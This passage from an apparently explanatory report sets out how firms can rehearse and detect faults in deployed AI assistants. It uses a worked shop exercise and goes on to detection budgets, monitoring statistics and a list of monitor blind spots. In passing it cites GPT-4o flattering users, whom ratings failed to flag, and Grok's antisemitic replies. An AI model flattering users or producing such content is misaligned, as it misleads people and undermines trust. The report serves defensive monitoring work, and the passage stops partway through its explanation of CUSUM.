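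Google's material, which Kumakaw presented at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST in May 2026, also covers malfunction. The examples include hallucinations and an AI agent that draws a wrong inference and then takes the wrong action. Kumakaw offers no script but recommends a single owner who sets priorities and steers the response. The list also includes the risk that, when a product personalises its answers, users may believe someone has compromised their personal information. This would make a good script in which the users are mistaken and the right decision is to leave the service running. Without such a script, staff may learn to expect every exercise to end with switching something off.

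Whether a firm classes a malfunction as an incident can decide who deals with it. *Responding to AI Incidents*, a presentation by two lawyers and a consultant (Bruder, Lilley and Driscoll), sorts its examples into AI that someone attacks, AI or data that someone misuses, and AI that breaks. The last group includes a drifting model and a badly implemented agent that floods the company's other systems with requests. But malfunctions are missing from the presentation's six key categories of incident, which are five kinds of attack or abuse plus employees' unauthorised use of AI. If a firm's plan contains only those six, a report of drift may go to the product team as an ordinary quality issue, without anyone starting to time the incident response.

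Bruder and colleagues recommend several small sessions in addition to one company-wide exercise, because the possible problems are so varied. They add that a firm may use an exercise to decide how to handle a new problem, as much as to practise skills it already has. For malfunctions, deciding is probably the more common use, since few firms have a settled procedure to practise.

Experts seem to think this kind of preparation is cost-effective. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank areas of work. Incident response frameworks and playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness but were not in the top ten for importance. The ranking is about security, so it is at best indirect evidence about malfunctions.

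### What financial supervisors ask for

Banks have long used stress tests, so their supervisors are a natural place to look for a standard. In January 2026, a committee of British MPs urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). The MPs were mainly thinking of market shocks that automated systems might trigger, rather than errors such as a chatbot giving the wrong refund policy.

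The Bank's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), replied in April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She rejected the charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach and agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis are valuable for AI. She wrote that the Bank was working to include AI scenarios in its cyber and operational testing of the financial sector. It was also studying, with foreign counterparts, when AI trading agents might all react to a shock in the same way. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had already published two severe but plausible scenarios for firms to use, both involving attackers who use new AI technologies.

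By November, the Bank of England was also worried about AI systems that misbehave without an attacker. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that recent incidents have shown how difficult it is to align and control AI agents. The Bank will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 stress test of cyber and operational resilience, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), and financial authorities planned to rehearse simultaneous incidents in December. Business Quarter describes the test mainly in terms of sophisticated cyber incidents and the disruption they cause. A related consultation on cyber risk clarifies existing rules without adding new ones.

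Guidance on *model risk*, the risk of losses from relying on a model, is more relevant to the support assistant's problem, because a model can be wrong without anyone attacking it. The Bank's supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), set out five principles in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). They apply to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. In October 2025, the PRA and 21 firms discussed how to apply the principles to AI, including ongoing monitoring. Breeden wrote that the Bank intended to build on the principles during 2026.

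In April 2026, three US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes sound practice as checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change, comparing its outputs with actual outcomes, and having procedures for responding to problems. These practices would suit a support assistant well, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to choose suitable controls through their own risk management. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, though supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

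None of these documents requires a bank to rehearse what it would do if its chatbot began giving wrong answers without obvious signs of failure, and for now a firm that wants such a scenario has to write its own. Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, wrote in September that understanding, testing and "establishing credible points of intervention" must come before regulation, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see 'sharper correction', Bank of England warns*.

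### A worked exercise

The shop chooses refund answers as the service and 500 faulty answers as the limit. It calculates the limit from the $3,000 its manager is willing to lose on one bad update. If the shop honours what its assistant promised at an average of $60 per refund, $3,000 covers 50 refunds. If one in ten customers who hear a wrong deadline relies on it and misses the real one, 500 faulty answers lead to 50 refunds.

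In the shop's chosen scenario, the symptom is that the assistant sometimes tells customers they have 60 days to return their shoes instead of 30. Refund deadlines come up in 4% of its 200,000 daily answers, or 8,000 a day, and one in five of those is wrong. That makes 1,600 faulty answers a day, the familiar fault rate of 0.8%. The cause, known only to the facilitator, is that the search step has sometimes retrieved an old holiday policy since an update.

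The direction of the error affects how the firm learns of it. If the assistant said 14 days instead of 30, customers would hurry or give up, and few would have reason to complain. A customer who is told 60 days finds out when the shop refuses her refund, and if she asked on the day she bought the shoes, that can't happen until a month later. The first complaints will therefore come from people who were already near or past the 30 days when they asked, and from the few who compare the answer with the website.

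The update goes live at 9 a.m. on Monday. The script keeps traffic steady for simplicity, which gives about 67 faulty answers an hour. The participants see only the middle column of the table.

| Time | What the facilitator reveals | Faulty answers so far |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | Nothing | 0 |
| Monday, noon | Response times, traffic, errors and server load are normal | 200 |
| Monday, 7 p.m. | A customer asks why the chat says 60 days and the website says 30 | 667 |
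| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | The web team mentions that it rewrote the returns page last week | 1,600 |
| Tuesday, 11 a.m. | Two customers dispute refused refunds, one with a screenshot of the chat | 1,733 |
| Tuesday, noon | An engineer asks the assistant about refunds five times and gets the right answer each time | 1,800 |
| Tuesday, 1 p.m. | A search of Monday afternoon's refund answers shows that one in five said 60 days | 1,867 |

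Two of the disclosures are meant to mislead participants. The rewritten web page suggests an innocent explanation, that the customer saw an old copy. The engineer's test seems to clear the assistant, but an assistant that gets one refund answer in five wrong will still give five right answers in a row about a third of the time. With 20 attempts, she would have had a 99% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Bruder and colleagues list among the challenges of AI incidents that problems are hard to reproduce in a system that answers differently each time. Participants who have met this difficulty in an exercise are less likely to drop a real complaint after five failed attempts to reproduce it.

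Suppose the participants declare an incident at 1 p.m. on Tuesday, 28 hours after the update. The engineer knows how to roll the update back, but only the head of customer service may approve that, and she is on a plane. Approval takes three hours and the rollback takes one. To avoid guessing the approval time, the facilitator can have someone phone the head of customer service unannounced on an ordinary day and time how long she takes to decide.

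Customers stop receiving wrong deadlines after 32 hours, so exposure is 2,133 faulty answers, more than four times the limit. About 1,867 of these come before the team recognises the fault and 267 come afterwards, including 200 during the wait for approval. The shop should let the engineer act without approval, but that would only reduce exposure to 1,933.

No team could have passed this exercise. The 500th faulty answer went out at 4:30 p.m. on Monday, two and a half hours before the first complaint. A team that believed the first customer and stopped the assistant within a minute of the complaint would still have let through 667 faulty answers. If real complaints would arrive as late as they do in the script, the shop can't keep to its limit by relying on them, however well it trains its staff.

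### The detection budget

The shop can also start from the limit and work backwards. If containment were instant, all 500 tolerable answers could occur before detection, and the time available would be 500 / 1,600 of a day, or 7.5 hours. That is the detection budget. Since containment takes time in practice, the general formula is:

detection budget = limit ÷ (answers per day × fault rate) − time to contain

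If containment takes four hours, as it did in the exercise, the monitor's budget for finding the fault falls to 3.5 hours. If the engineer may act alone, containment takes one hour and the budget is 6.5 hours. Faster containment made little difference to the exercise's result because detection was so slow, but it nearly doubles the budget.

| Fault | Faulty answers per hour | Budget if containment is instant | Budget if containment takes 4 hours |
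|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08% of answers | 7 | 75 hours | 71 hours |
| 0.8% of answers | 67 | 7.5 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 16% of answers | 1,333 | 22.5 minutes | none |
| 0.8%, in a canary release to 5% of customers | 3 | 150 hours | 146 hours |

The 16% in the table is the rate from the worst hour of Anthropic's routing bug. At that rate, more than 5,300 faulty answers would get through during four hours of containment, so the shop would break its limit even if it recognised the fault immediately. A canary release helps far more than the team could plausibly gain by reacting faster. It extends 7.5 hours to more than six days, although it also leaves a monitor with only a twentieth as many faulty answers to detect.

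The 7.5-hour budget is based on questions arriving evenly around the clock. If 80% of them arrive in the 12 hours after 9 a.m., an update released at 9 a.m. produces about 107 faulty answers an hour, and the budget falls to 4.7 hours. Releasing the update at 9 p.m. would give the shop more time to respond, but all its staff might be asleep.

The budget depends as much on the limit as on the fault rate. Tolerating 1,000 faulty answers instead of 500 would double the budget to 15 hours. For an answer as dangerous as the one about the recalled battery, the tolerable number is close to zero, and so is the budget. No monitor that checks answers after customers see them can meet it, so the firm would have to check such answers beforehand or not let the assistant answer at all.

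The published cases suggest that 7.5 hours is demanding, since even xAI, the quickest of the firms, may have needed 13.

### Do scenarios only repeat known failures?

People can only write scenarios about failures they can imagine, and the easiest to imagine are those recently in the news. After Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, for example, it was easy to write a scenario in which a chatbot does the same. A firm that rehearses old failures may get better at handling faults it has already fixed than at handling new ones.

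Designing scenarios by symptom is meant to let a team prepare for a fault without knowing what might cause it. The Claude faults of 2025 are a fair test of this approach. One of them came from a compiler bug that hardly anyone would have written a script about. But a team needs no knowledge of compilers to write a script in which a small share of fluent answers contain a wrong word and the fault disappears when engineers look for it. A team that had rehearsed this script would have met the main difficulties of the real case: inconsistent complaints, failed attempts to reproduce the fault, and benchmarks that stayed normal.

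Scenarios prepare a team less well for symptoms that nobody has thought of. A team that always imagines angry customers will not write a scenario like the GPT-4o case, in which customers were delighted and ratings rose. One remedy is to vary the symptoms systematically. A fault can be sudden, intermittent, slow or welcome to users. It can affect few answers, some or most, and it can be spread evenly or concentrated in one group of customers. That gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations, which a small team could sketch on paper in a few days. The grid would have included a slow fault that few users minded, which roughly describes OpenAI's goblins, though even a diligent team would not have predicted that specific fault.

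A firm needs a broad description of the symptoms to choose its scenarios and a narrow one to run them. "The answers get worse" would fit all five published cases, but nobody could use it to count the faulty answers or decide which monitor should detect them. A symptom such as "One refund answer in five says 60 days" is narrow enough to score.

The script also has to include a cause eventually, because the cause determines which remedies work. In the shop's exercise, rollback succeeded because an update had caused the fault. The facilitator could run the same script again with a different hidden cause, such as an unannounced change by the model's supplier. The complaints and the failed test would be identical, but rollback wouldn't help, and the participants would have to stop the assistant from handling refund questions while they looked for the cause. A third version could combine two unrelated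 faults, as in both of Anthropic's cases, so that fixing one would seem to fail because the other was still producing complaints.

A scenario can show the shop that it has 7.5 hours, but participants who say "our monitoring would catch that" are guessing. To find out, engineers have to introduce a fault deliberately and measure how long the alarm takes to go off.

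## Which signals can monitoring read?

Before engineers can time an alarm, they have to choose what sets it off. They can use the text of the answers, the records of which software and documents produced them, and whatever customers report afterwards. NIST surveyed how firms do this in 2025, with three workshops for more than 200 specialists and a review of 87 papers. In the resulting document, NIST AI 800-4, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, sort monitoring into six categories:

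- Functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- Operational: does the infrastructure provide a consistent service?
- Human factors: are the outputs of high quality, and is the system transparent to people?
- Security: can the system withstand attacks and misuse?
- Compliance: does the system follow laws and other rules?
- Large-scale impacts: does the system promote human flourishing?

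A wrong refund deadline is a functionality problem, and flattery is mostly a human factors problem. The usual server dashboards cover only operational problems. For functionality, practitioners reported that drift is hard to detect, that they have too few reliable right answers to compare outputs with, and that there is no settled way to choose a baseline. One said it was often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how". The document collects such opinions and doesn't measure how well any method works.

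### Fixed rules

The simplest monitor is a short program that checks every answer against fixed rules. It can flag letters from a script the customer didn't use, code with broken syntax, or a forbidden phrase. The check takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to produce the answer, so the shop can run it on all 200,000 answers a day. The shop can also run it before the customer sees anything and hold back the answers that fail, so that they add nothing to exposure.

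A rule that checks for unexpected writing systems would have suited Anthropic's output corruption of August 2025, which put Thai and Chinese characters into English answers. The shop could also write a rule for its refund fault that finds the number of days in any answer about returns and raises an alert unless it is 30. With 67 faulty answers an hour, the first alert would probably come within a few minutes of the update.

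Somebody has to think of each rule before the fault happens. A shop with a rule for refund deadlines may have none for delivery charges or loyalty points, and the refund rule can miss a deadline written as "two months". Rules also need exceptions for correct answers, such as Thai characters for a customer who asks how to say "thank you" in Thai, or a 60-day return period for a brand that allows it.

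### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier is a model trained to recognise particular kinds of harmful text, such as hate speech or instructions for making weapons. It scores how likely each answer is to fall into a forbidden category. According to Sidhu and colleagues, providers arrange these classifiers in layers. Fast ones screen requests and answers in real time, and slower ones that need more compute re-examine whatever the fast ones flag. Providers also periodically review stored logs for failures that the real-time checks missed.

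Unlike a list of forbidden phrases, a classifier can recognise abuse in words nobody anticipated, so a good one would probably have flagged many of Grok's antisemitic replies in July 2025. It won't catch a wrong deadline in a polite answer. Its mistakes also tend to repeat. If its developers never trained it to recognise flattery, it will keep missing flattery no matter how many answers it checks.

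Microsoft recommends watching for shifts in classifier scores as well as for individual violations. If the average hate-speech score doubles overnight, something has changed, even if every answer is still under the limit. Classifiers require human work as well as computing. Sidhu and colleagues point out that people have to check the alerts, and that a more sensitive classifier produces more of them.

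### Model judges

A model judge can check for things that no rule or classifier covers. The firm gives a second language model the customer's question, the assistant's answer and a list of criteria, and asks for a verdict. If each verdict costs 0.7 cents, judging every answer would cost the shop $1,400 a day, nearly half of what its manager is willing to lose on one bad update. Judging a random 1% would cost $14 a day, and that sample of 2,000 would contain about 16 of the day's 1,600 faulty answers.

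The judge also needs something to compare the answer with. In the shop's exercise, the search step sometimes retrieved an old holiday policy. If the judge receives the same text, the wrong answer of "60 days" will match it. To catch the error, the shop has to supply the current policy separately, but many questions have no such reference. Rao and colleagues cite research that found correct labels for live data are often late, costly or unavailable.

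Judges make mistakes, and accuracy alone is a poor measure of their usefulness. Suppose 0.8% of answers are faulty, and a judge flags 90% of the faulty answers and 5% of the good ones. It is right about 95% of the time, whereas a judge that approved everything would be right 99.2% of the time. The first judge flags 0.9 × 0.8% + 0.05 × 99.2% = 5.68% of answers, compared with 5% when none are faulty, and only about one in eight of the answers it flags is faulty.

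The shop can still estimate the fault rate by correcting for the judge's errors:

fault rate = (share flagged − share of good answers flagged) ÷ (share of faulty answers flagged − share of good answers flagged)

Here that gives (5.68% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 0.8%. But the estimate is sensitive to small changes in the judge's error rates. If the judge flags 4.5% of good answers instead of 5%, the true fault rate is about 1.4%. The shop therefore has to measure the judge's two error rates on answers that people have labelled, and measure them again whenever the judge or its instructions change.

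A model asked to classify text can heavily favour one answer. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft experiment in which a model tried to distinguish 100 queries from real users from 100 written by another model. It was right 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It called most of the queries human, so it recognised 92% of the human ones but only 16% of the artificial ones. When the instructions listed typical signs of artificial text, it recognised 39% of the artificial queries and its overall accuracy rose to 65%. Spotting faulty answers is a different task, so these figures don't carry over, but a model used for monitoring could have a similar bias.

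Levit and colleagues also used a judge to score an Excel assistant's work from 1 to 5. The assistant averaged 4.29 for accuracy on a test set staff had compiled by hand over the years, and 3.71 on a new set that matched the mix of requests from real users. A firm whose live scores fell this much would have to check whether customers had started asking harder questions before concluding that the assistant had got worse.

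### Probe sets

The questions in a probe set stay the same, so a change in the answers can't be due to a change in what customers ask. The shop might ask its assistant every ten minutes how long a customer has to return a pair of shoes. It could also submit a terrible business idea and record how warmly the assistant praises it, since there are few other ways to catch faults that customers enjoy, such as flattery.

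Probes that test only whether a model has changed can be extremely cheap. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and record the probabilities the model assigns to the most likely first words of its reply. They do this several times, average the logarithm of each word's probability, and compare the averages with earlier ones. The probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, partly because a server processes each request together with a changing group of others. They repeatedly shuffle the old and new measurements into random groups and recalculate the difference to find out how large a difference chance alone can produce.

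The tests covered 290 altered versions of five small open models, with alterations ranging from drastic changes to a single step of extra training. The accuracy score in the table is the chance that comparing an altered model with the original shows a larger difference than comparing the original with itself, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Accuracy score | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
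|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the first word after "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Statistical comparison of short replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The margin of error is wide enough that the algebra questions may be just as accurate, but the difference in cost is clear.

Chauvin and colleagues then sent the probe hourly to 189 commercial services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't reply and two declined to give details, so it is unclear how many of the changes were real or harmful. Their alarm compared each day's measurements with the previous day's, which works for sudden changes but could miss a slow one that makes little difference from day to day.

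Only 23% of the services that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, reveal the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes their method for detecting changes without these probabilities. It uses prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first words. With randomness set to its minimum, a model normally starts its reply to a given prompt with the same word every time. On one of these prompts the first word varies, and a tiny change in the model's weights can noticeably shift how often each word appears. To find such prompts, the researchers send random prompts three times each and keep those that produce different replies, which takes fewer than 1,500 requests for most commercial services. The method costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest one that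 relies only on the text of replies.

Methods this sensitive will also react to harmless changes, such as a new type of graphics chip, and they don't show what changed, so they are most useful for deciding when to look more closely. They would also miss the shop's fault, because the letter "x" doesn't make the assistant look up a returns policy. A useful probe must go through the same system prompt, search step and routing as a customer's question. Even then, it can miss a fault on a few servers. With sticky routing like Anthropic's, probes from a single account might reach the same healthy server every time.

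### Distributions of answers

Engineers can also measure some property of the live answers, such as their length, and compare today's distribution with that of a normal period. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), the standard measures in commercial monitoring tools are the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous quantities and the population stability index for categories.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of answers were under 50 words last month and 55% are today, the gap at 50 words is 15 percentage points, and the test uses the widest such gap at any length. *You've Changed* (2025) applied it to texts that models wrote in response to a set of prompts. Simple features such as word count and the share of words longer than six letters were enough to tell whether two batches came from the same model.

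For the *population stability index* (PSI), engineers sort answers into bins. If p is a bin's share of answers in the normal period and q is its share now, then

PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q / p)

where the sum runs over all bins. A bin whose share hasn't changed contributes zero, and any change in either direction adds to the total. Suppose that 0.1% of the support assistant's answers normally mention a 60-day deadline, because of the one brand that allows it, and that the faulty update then turns another 0.8% from "30 days" into "60 days".

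| Deadline in the answer | Normal share (p) | Share today (q) | (q − p) ln(q / p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3.9% | 3.1% | 0.002 |
| 60 days | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.018 |
| None | 96.0% | 96.0% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.019 |

By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 counts as stable, so this fault would raise no alarm. Suppose instead that nothing is wrong, but it is the week after Christmas and refund questions have tripled from 4% to 12% of the total. With the same bins, the index is 0.095, nearly five times as high. A distribution can also change because of a sale, a new product or a deliberate improvement. A fault can also leave the distribution almost unchanged. If the shop had grouped its answers by length, the index for this fault would be almost zero, since "60 days" is as long as "30 days".

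The index works much better if the shop calculates it for refund answers alone. The share of those answers that say "60 days" rises from 2.5% to 22.5%, and the index is 0.49. The Christmas rush doesn't affect this index, because it changes how many customers ask about refunds, not what the assistant tells them.

Bins only work if someone has decided what to sort by. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) avoids this by comparing the texts themselves. A model first converts each answer into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A function k, the *kernel*, then turns any two embeddings into a similarity score. With n old answers x and m new answers y, *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the standard estimate:

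MMD² = [1 / n(n − 1)] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / m(m − 1)] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / nm] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two sums leave out the comparison of each answer with itself. The formula adds the average similarity among old answers to the average similarity among new answers, then subtracts twice the average similarity between old and new answers. If nothing has changed, an old answer resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, so the result is close to zero. If the averages are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.55, the result is 0.10.

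Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares every pair of texts, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size. A thousand answers from each period need about 2 million comparisons, and ten thousand need 200 million. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) proposes a test that takes each old text, finds its nearest neighbours among all the texts, and counts how many of those are also old. If the samples are the same size and nothing has changed, about half of the neighbours should be old. In the paper's timing tests, this method handled larger samples than MMD before the GPU ran out of memory. The paper tried it on artificial data, machine-written text and hallucinations, which are less demanding than a live service whose customers keep changing their questions.

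MMD detects rare faults poorly. If a share ε of answers turns bad, MMD² is ε² times the squared distance between the bad answers and the good ones they replaced. At 0.8%, ε² is 0.000064, and the distance is also tiny here because "30 days" and "60 days" have nearly the same embedding. If MMD is computed on refund answers alone, ε is 20% and MMD² is 625 times as large.

The method is better suited to changes that affect every answer a little. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) applies it to answers to fixed prompts, using a kernel that counts the positions where two answers differ. The paper finds that the method works well for compressed, watermarked or retrained models. The same method scored 0.670 in Chauvin and colleagues' test, where many of the changes were deliberately slight.

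All these comparisons depend on which period counts as normal. If the shop always compares this week with last week, a slow decline becomes part of what is normal. Comparing with a fixed month avoids that, but that month eventually goes out of date as the shop changes its products and prices.

### Word counts

A program can count every word and short phrase in the day's answers and rank them by how much their use has grown. This takes little compute, and nobody has to guess the fault beforehand. In the shop's case, answers containing "60 days" would rise from 200 to 1,800 a day, putting the phrase near the top of the list. Counting also works for detecting verbal habits, such as OpenAI's goblins, and stray characters from other scripts.

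Counting works less well when the errors vary. A bug that turned "30 days" into 14, 21, 45 or 90 at random would raise the count of each phrase only slightly. The list will also include many harmless entries, such as the name of a new shoe, and with tens of thousands of words to track, some rare ones will appear unusually often on any given day by chance. Someone has to read the list and decide what matters, and OpenAI lost four months at that step.

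### Ratings, complaints and public posts

Customers sometimes notice faults that nobody thought to measure. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents include failures that machines detect easily, so the share people report is probably higher for fluent but wrong answers.

A firm can use this signal by counting thumbs-down ratings, complaints and public posts per 10,000 answers, sorting them by topic and comparing them with the usual level. Counting takes little work, but someone has to read the complaints. The complaints also come late, as in the shop's exercise. Microsoft warns that firms without better signals may first learn of an incident from complaints or social media, which don't give early enough warning.

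The people who respond aren't typical either. A workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that customers tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Ratings also depend on what people ask for. In Levit and colleagues' data, 27% of the 5,293 rated interactions received a thumbs-up, compared with 51% of those in which the user asked for a summary. If more customers began asking for summaries, the average rating would rise even if the answers got no better.

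Ratings don't reveal a fault that customers like, as with GPT-4o, or can't recognise. A customer who is wrongly told that she has 60 days to return her shoes may well give the answer a thumbs-up.

### Splitting the results

A fault that barely moves the overall average may be obvious in one part of the service. Suppose 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers and half of the answers from those servers are bad. The fault rate is then 0.4% across the whole service, which is easy to miss, but 50% on those servers. The shop would see this at once if it split its results by route.

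Dividing the data in other ways can help with other faults. Comparing a new version with the old one over the same hours removes the effect of holidays such as Christmas, because both versions receive the same kinds of questions. Splitting by platform would have helped with Anthropic's output corruption, which affected only servers with one type of chip. Splitting by language can reveal a fault that affects only Polish, and splitting by customer group can reveal one that affects only programmers.

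To do any of this, the firm has to attach details to every answer, such as the version, the server and the documents that the search step retrieved. Rao and colleagues list scattered logs as a barrier, because the parts of a large system often have separate logs that are hard to combine. The shop's fault would be easy to trace if each record included the returns policy used for the answer.

Splitting the answers too finely leaves very few in each group. Three versions, three platforms, ten routes, eight languages and five customer groups make 3,600 combinations, with about 56 answers each per day. At a fault rate of 0.8%, most combinations would contain no faulty answers on a given day. In practice, the shop would split by one or two of these attributes at a time.

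### Privacy

Engineers often aren't allowed to read the conversations behind an unusual metric, even though that is the obvious way to investigate it. Many firms keep few logs, delete them quickly and remove names from them. This protects customers' privacy, but Microsoft notes that it leaves investigators with less evidence of what a user saw. Microsoft advises firms to resolve this conflict before an incident.

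Levit and colleagues' monitoring system, which Microsoft runs in office software with hundreds of millions of users, is meant to work without anyone reading users' requests. Inside a protected environment, a model labels each request on 17 points, such as its purpose, tone and subject, and ordinary software adds four more, such as its length and language. Only the labels leave that environment, and engineers compare the daily totals with their test sets. The old hand-made test set for Excel scored 0.284 against a week of live traffic in April 2026, on a scale where 1 is an identical mix of requests and 0 is no better than chance. An artificial set built from the labels scored 0.917.

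Labels can also point to a defect. For questions about Excel files, the team recorded whether the answer depended on formulas, filters, charts or cell styling, and dissatisfaction was above average for all four. The software had been removing some of this information to save space before passing the file to the model. But none of the four differences was statistically significant, and after repairing the software, the team rechecked only five failed cases of each kind, of which between one and three now succeeded.

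The main limitation of labels is that they cover only the features someone chose. These labels describe the requests, so the shop's refund fault would not change them, and labels for tone or subject would not have revealed a model's habit of mentioning goblins. The labelling model also tended to record rare emotions, such as uncertainty, as neutral, so the labels were most likely to miss the unusual cases.

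A firm can also run its rules and judges inside the protected environment and export only the totals. Engineers would then learn that 1,600 answers had failed a check without seeing any of them. Even totals can expose people when a group is very small, so the firm may have to suppress low counts, which limits how finely it can split the results. Rao and colleagues quote a description of this problem as a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". Complaints can partly solve it, because a customer who reports a bad answer can agree to let staff read it.

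### Which signals suit which faults

The table sets each signal against the four outward forms of fault.

| Signal | Sudden and glaring | Intermittent | Slow | Welcomed by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Good if a rule fits | Good if a rule fits, since they cover every answer | Poor unless someone tracks the failure rate | Poor |
| Safety classifiers | Good for harmful text | Good for harmful text | Fair, through rising scores | Poor unless trained to recognise flattery |
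| Model judges | Good | Depends on the size of the sample | Good if the judge stays the same | Good if the criteria cover flattery |
| Probe sets | Good | Poor unless probes reach every route | Good against a fixed baseline | Good if some probes invite flattery |
| Distributions | Good | Poor overall, better within groups | Good against a fixed baseline | Fair: shows a change, not whether it is bad |
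| Word counts | Good | Good if the same words recur | Good against a fixed baseline | Fair, through stock phrases of praise |
| Ratings, complaints and posts | Good, but only after customers are affected | Poor, because reports conflict | Poor, because complaints rise gradually | Misleading, because ratings improve |

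## How long does a monitor need to be sure?

How long a monitor takes to detect a fault depends on how often the fault occurs, how many answers the monitor checks, how often it misjudges them, and how many false alarms the firm will accept. The shop's support assistant gives 200,000 answers a day, and 0.8% of them state the wrong refund deadline. The monitor has 7.5 hours to detect this fault if containment is instant, and 3.5 hours if containment takes four hours.

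### A perfect reader

Suppose a reviewer reads randomly chosen answers and never misjudges one, and the assistant normally makes no mistakes of this kind. If the fault rate is p, the chance that n answers are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. The reviewer therefore needs to read about 375 answers for a 95% chance of seeing a faulty one if the fault rate is 0.8%, and about 30,000 if it is 1 in 10,000.

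A reader who checks 2,000 answers a day, or 1% of the traffic, needs 4.5 hours to read 375 answers at the higher fault rate and 15 days to read 30,000 at the lower one. The assistant gives about 67 faulty answers an hour at the higher rate and 20 a day at the lower one, so the exposure is about 300 faulty answers in both cases. For a perfect reader, exposure depends only on the share of traffic she reads.

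### Counting a judge's flags

The shop uses a model judge instead, which catches 80% of faulty answers and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. It also checks 2,000 answers a day and normally flags about 40 of them. During the fault, when 0.8% of answers are faulty, the share it flags rises from 2% to 0.8 × 0.8% + 0.02 × 99.2% = 2.62%, or about 52 a day.

Twelve extra flags are hard to notice because the count varies by chance. Its standard deviation, the typical size of that variation, is about 6, and a day with 52 or more flags happens about once a month when nothing is wrong. The shop therefore raises an alarm only when the count is three standard deviations above normal, which chance alone produces in about one test in 740. It also wants an 80% chance of an alarm if the fault is real. NIST's *Sample sizes required* uses a normal approximation to work out how many items such a test needs. Here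 the formula is

n = [3√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the normal share of flags, p₁ is the share during the fault, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance. The result is about 7,900 judged answers, which takes four days, and some 6,300 faulty answers reach customers in that time. In 7.5 hours, the judge reads only 625 answers and flags about 16 of them instead of 12 or 13.

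| Fault rate | Budget if containment is instant | Perfect reader, 1% of traffic | Counting the judge's flags, 1% of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 75 hours | 45 hours | about a year |
| 0.8% | 7.5 hours | 4.5 hours | 4 days |
| 16% | 22.5 minutes | 13 minutes | about 40 minutes |

(The normal approximation is poor for very small samples, so the 40 minutes come from exact binomial probabilities.)

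The judge needs so many answers to detect rare faults because the formula divides by the square of the shift in flags. If the fault rate halves, a perfect reader needs twice as many answers, but the judge needs nearly four times as many.

Only about a quarter of the answers flagged during the fault are faulty (0.64 ÷ 2.62 = 24%), but a person who reads the flagged answers can still do much better than a program that counts them. Someone who knows the returns policy would find about 13 wrong deadlines among the day's 52 flags, and would have a 95% chance of finding the first within 5.6 hours, which would meet the 7.5-hour budget but not the 3.5-hour one. But the shop would need staff at all hours who are allowed to read conversations, and they would have to recognise the first wrong deadline as more than an ordinary mistake.

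### A rule on every answer

A reliable rule about refund deadlines can check all 200,000 answers. If the faulty answers break that rule, it will flag one about every 54 seconds.

Some correct answers will break the rule too, such as the 200 a day that mention the one brand with a 60-day return period. The rule would normally flag one or two answers in ten minutes, and 12 or 13 during the fault. If the shop set its alarm to go off at nine flagged answers in ten minutes, it would have a false alarm less than once a year and an 87% chance of catching the fault in the first ten minutes, after about 11 faulty answers.

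The rule beats the judge by such a margin because it checks a hundred times as many answers and flags far fewer good ones.

### Page's running total

The simplest way to watch the judge's flags is to compare each day's count with a limit. Engineers call this a Shewhart chart. With a limit of three standard deviations, the shop's alarm would go off at 59 flags, a count the fault reaches on only about one day in five. Counts of 52, 55, 50 and 56 on four days would not set it off, although together they are strong evidence of a fault. Bourazas explains in university lecture slides that judging each observation separately is fine for large, abrupt shifts but discards useful information about small, persistent ones.

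In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total instead. His method, called *CUSUM* for "cumulative sum", works like this for the shop:

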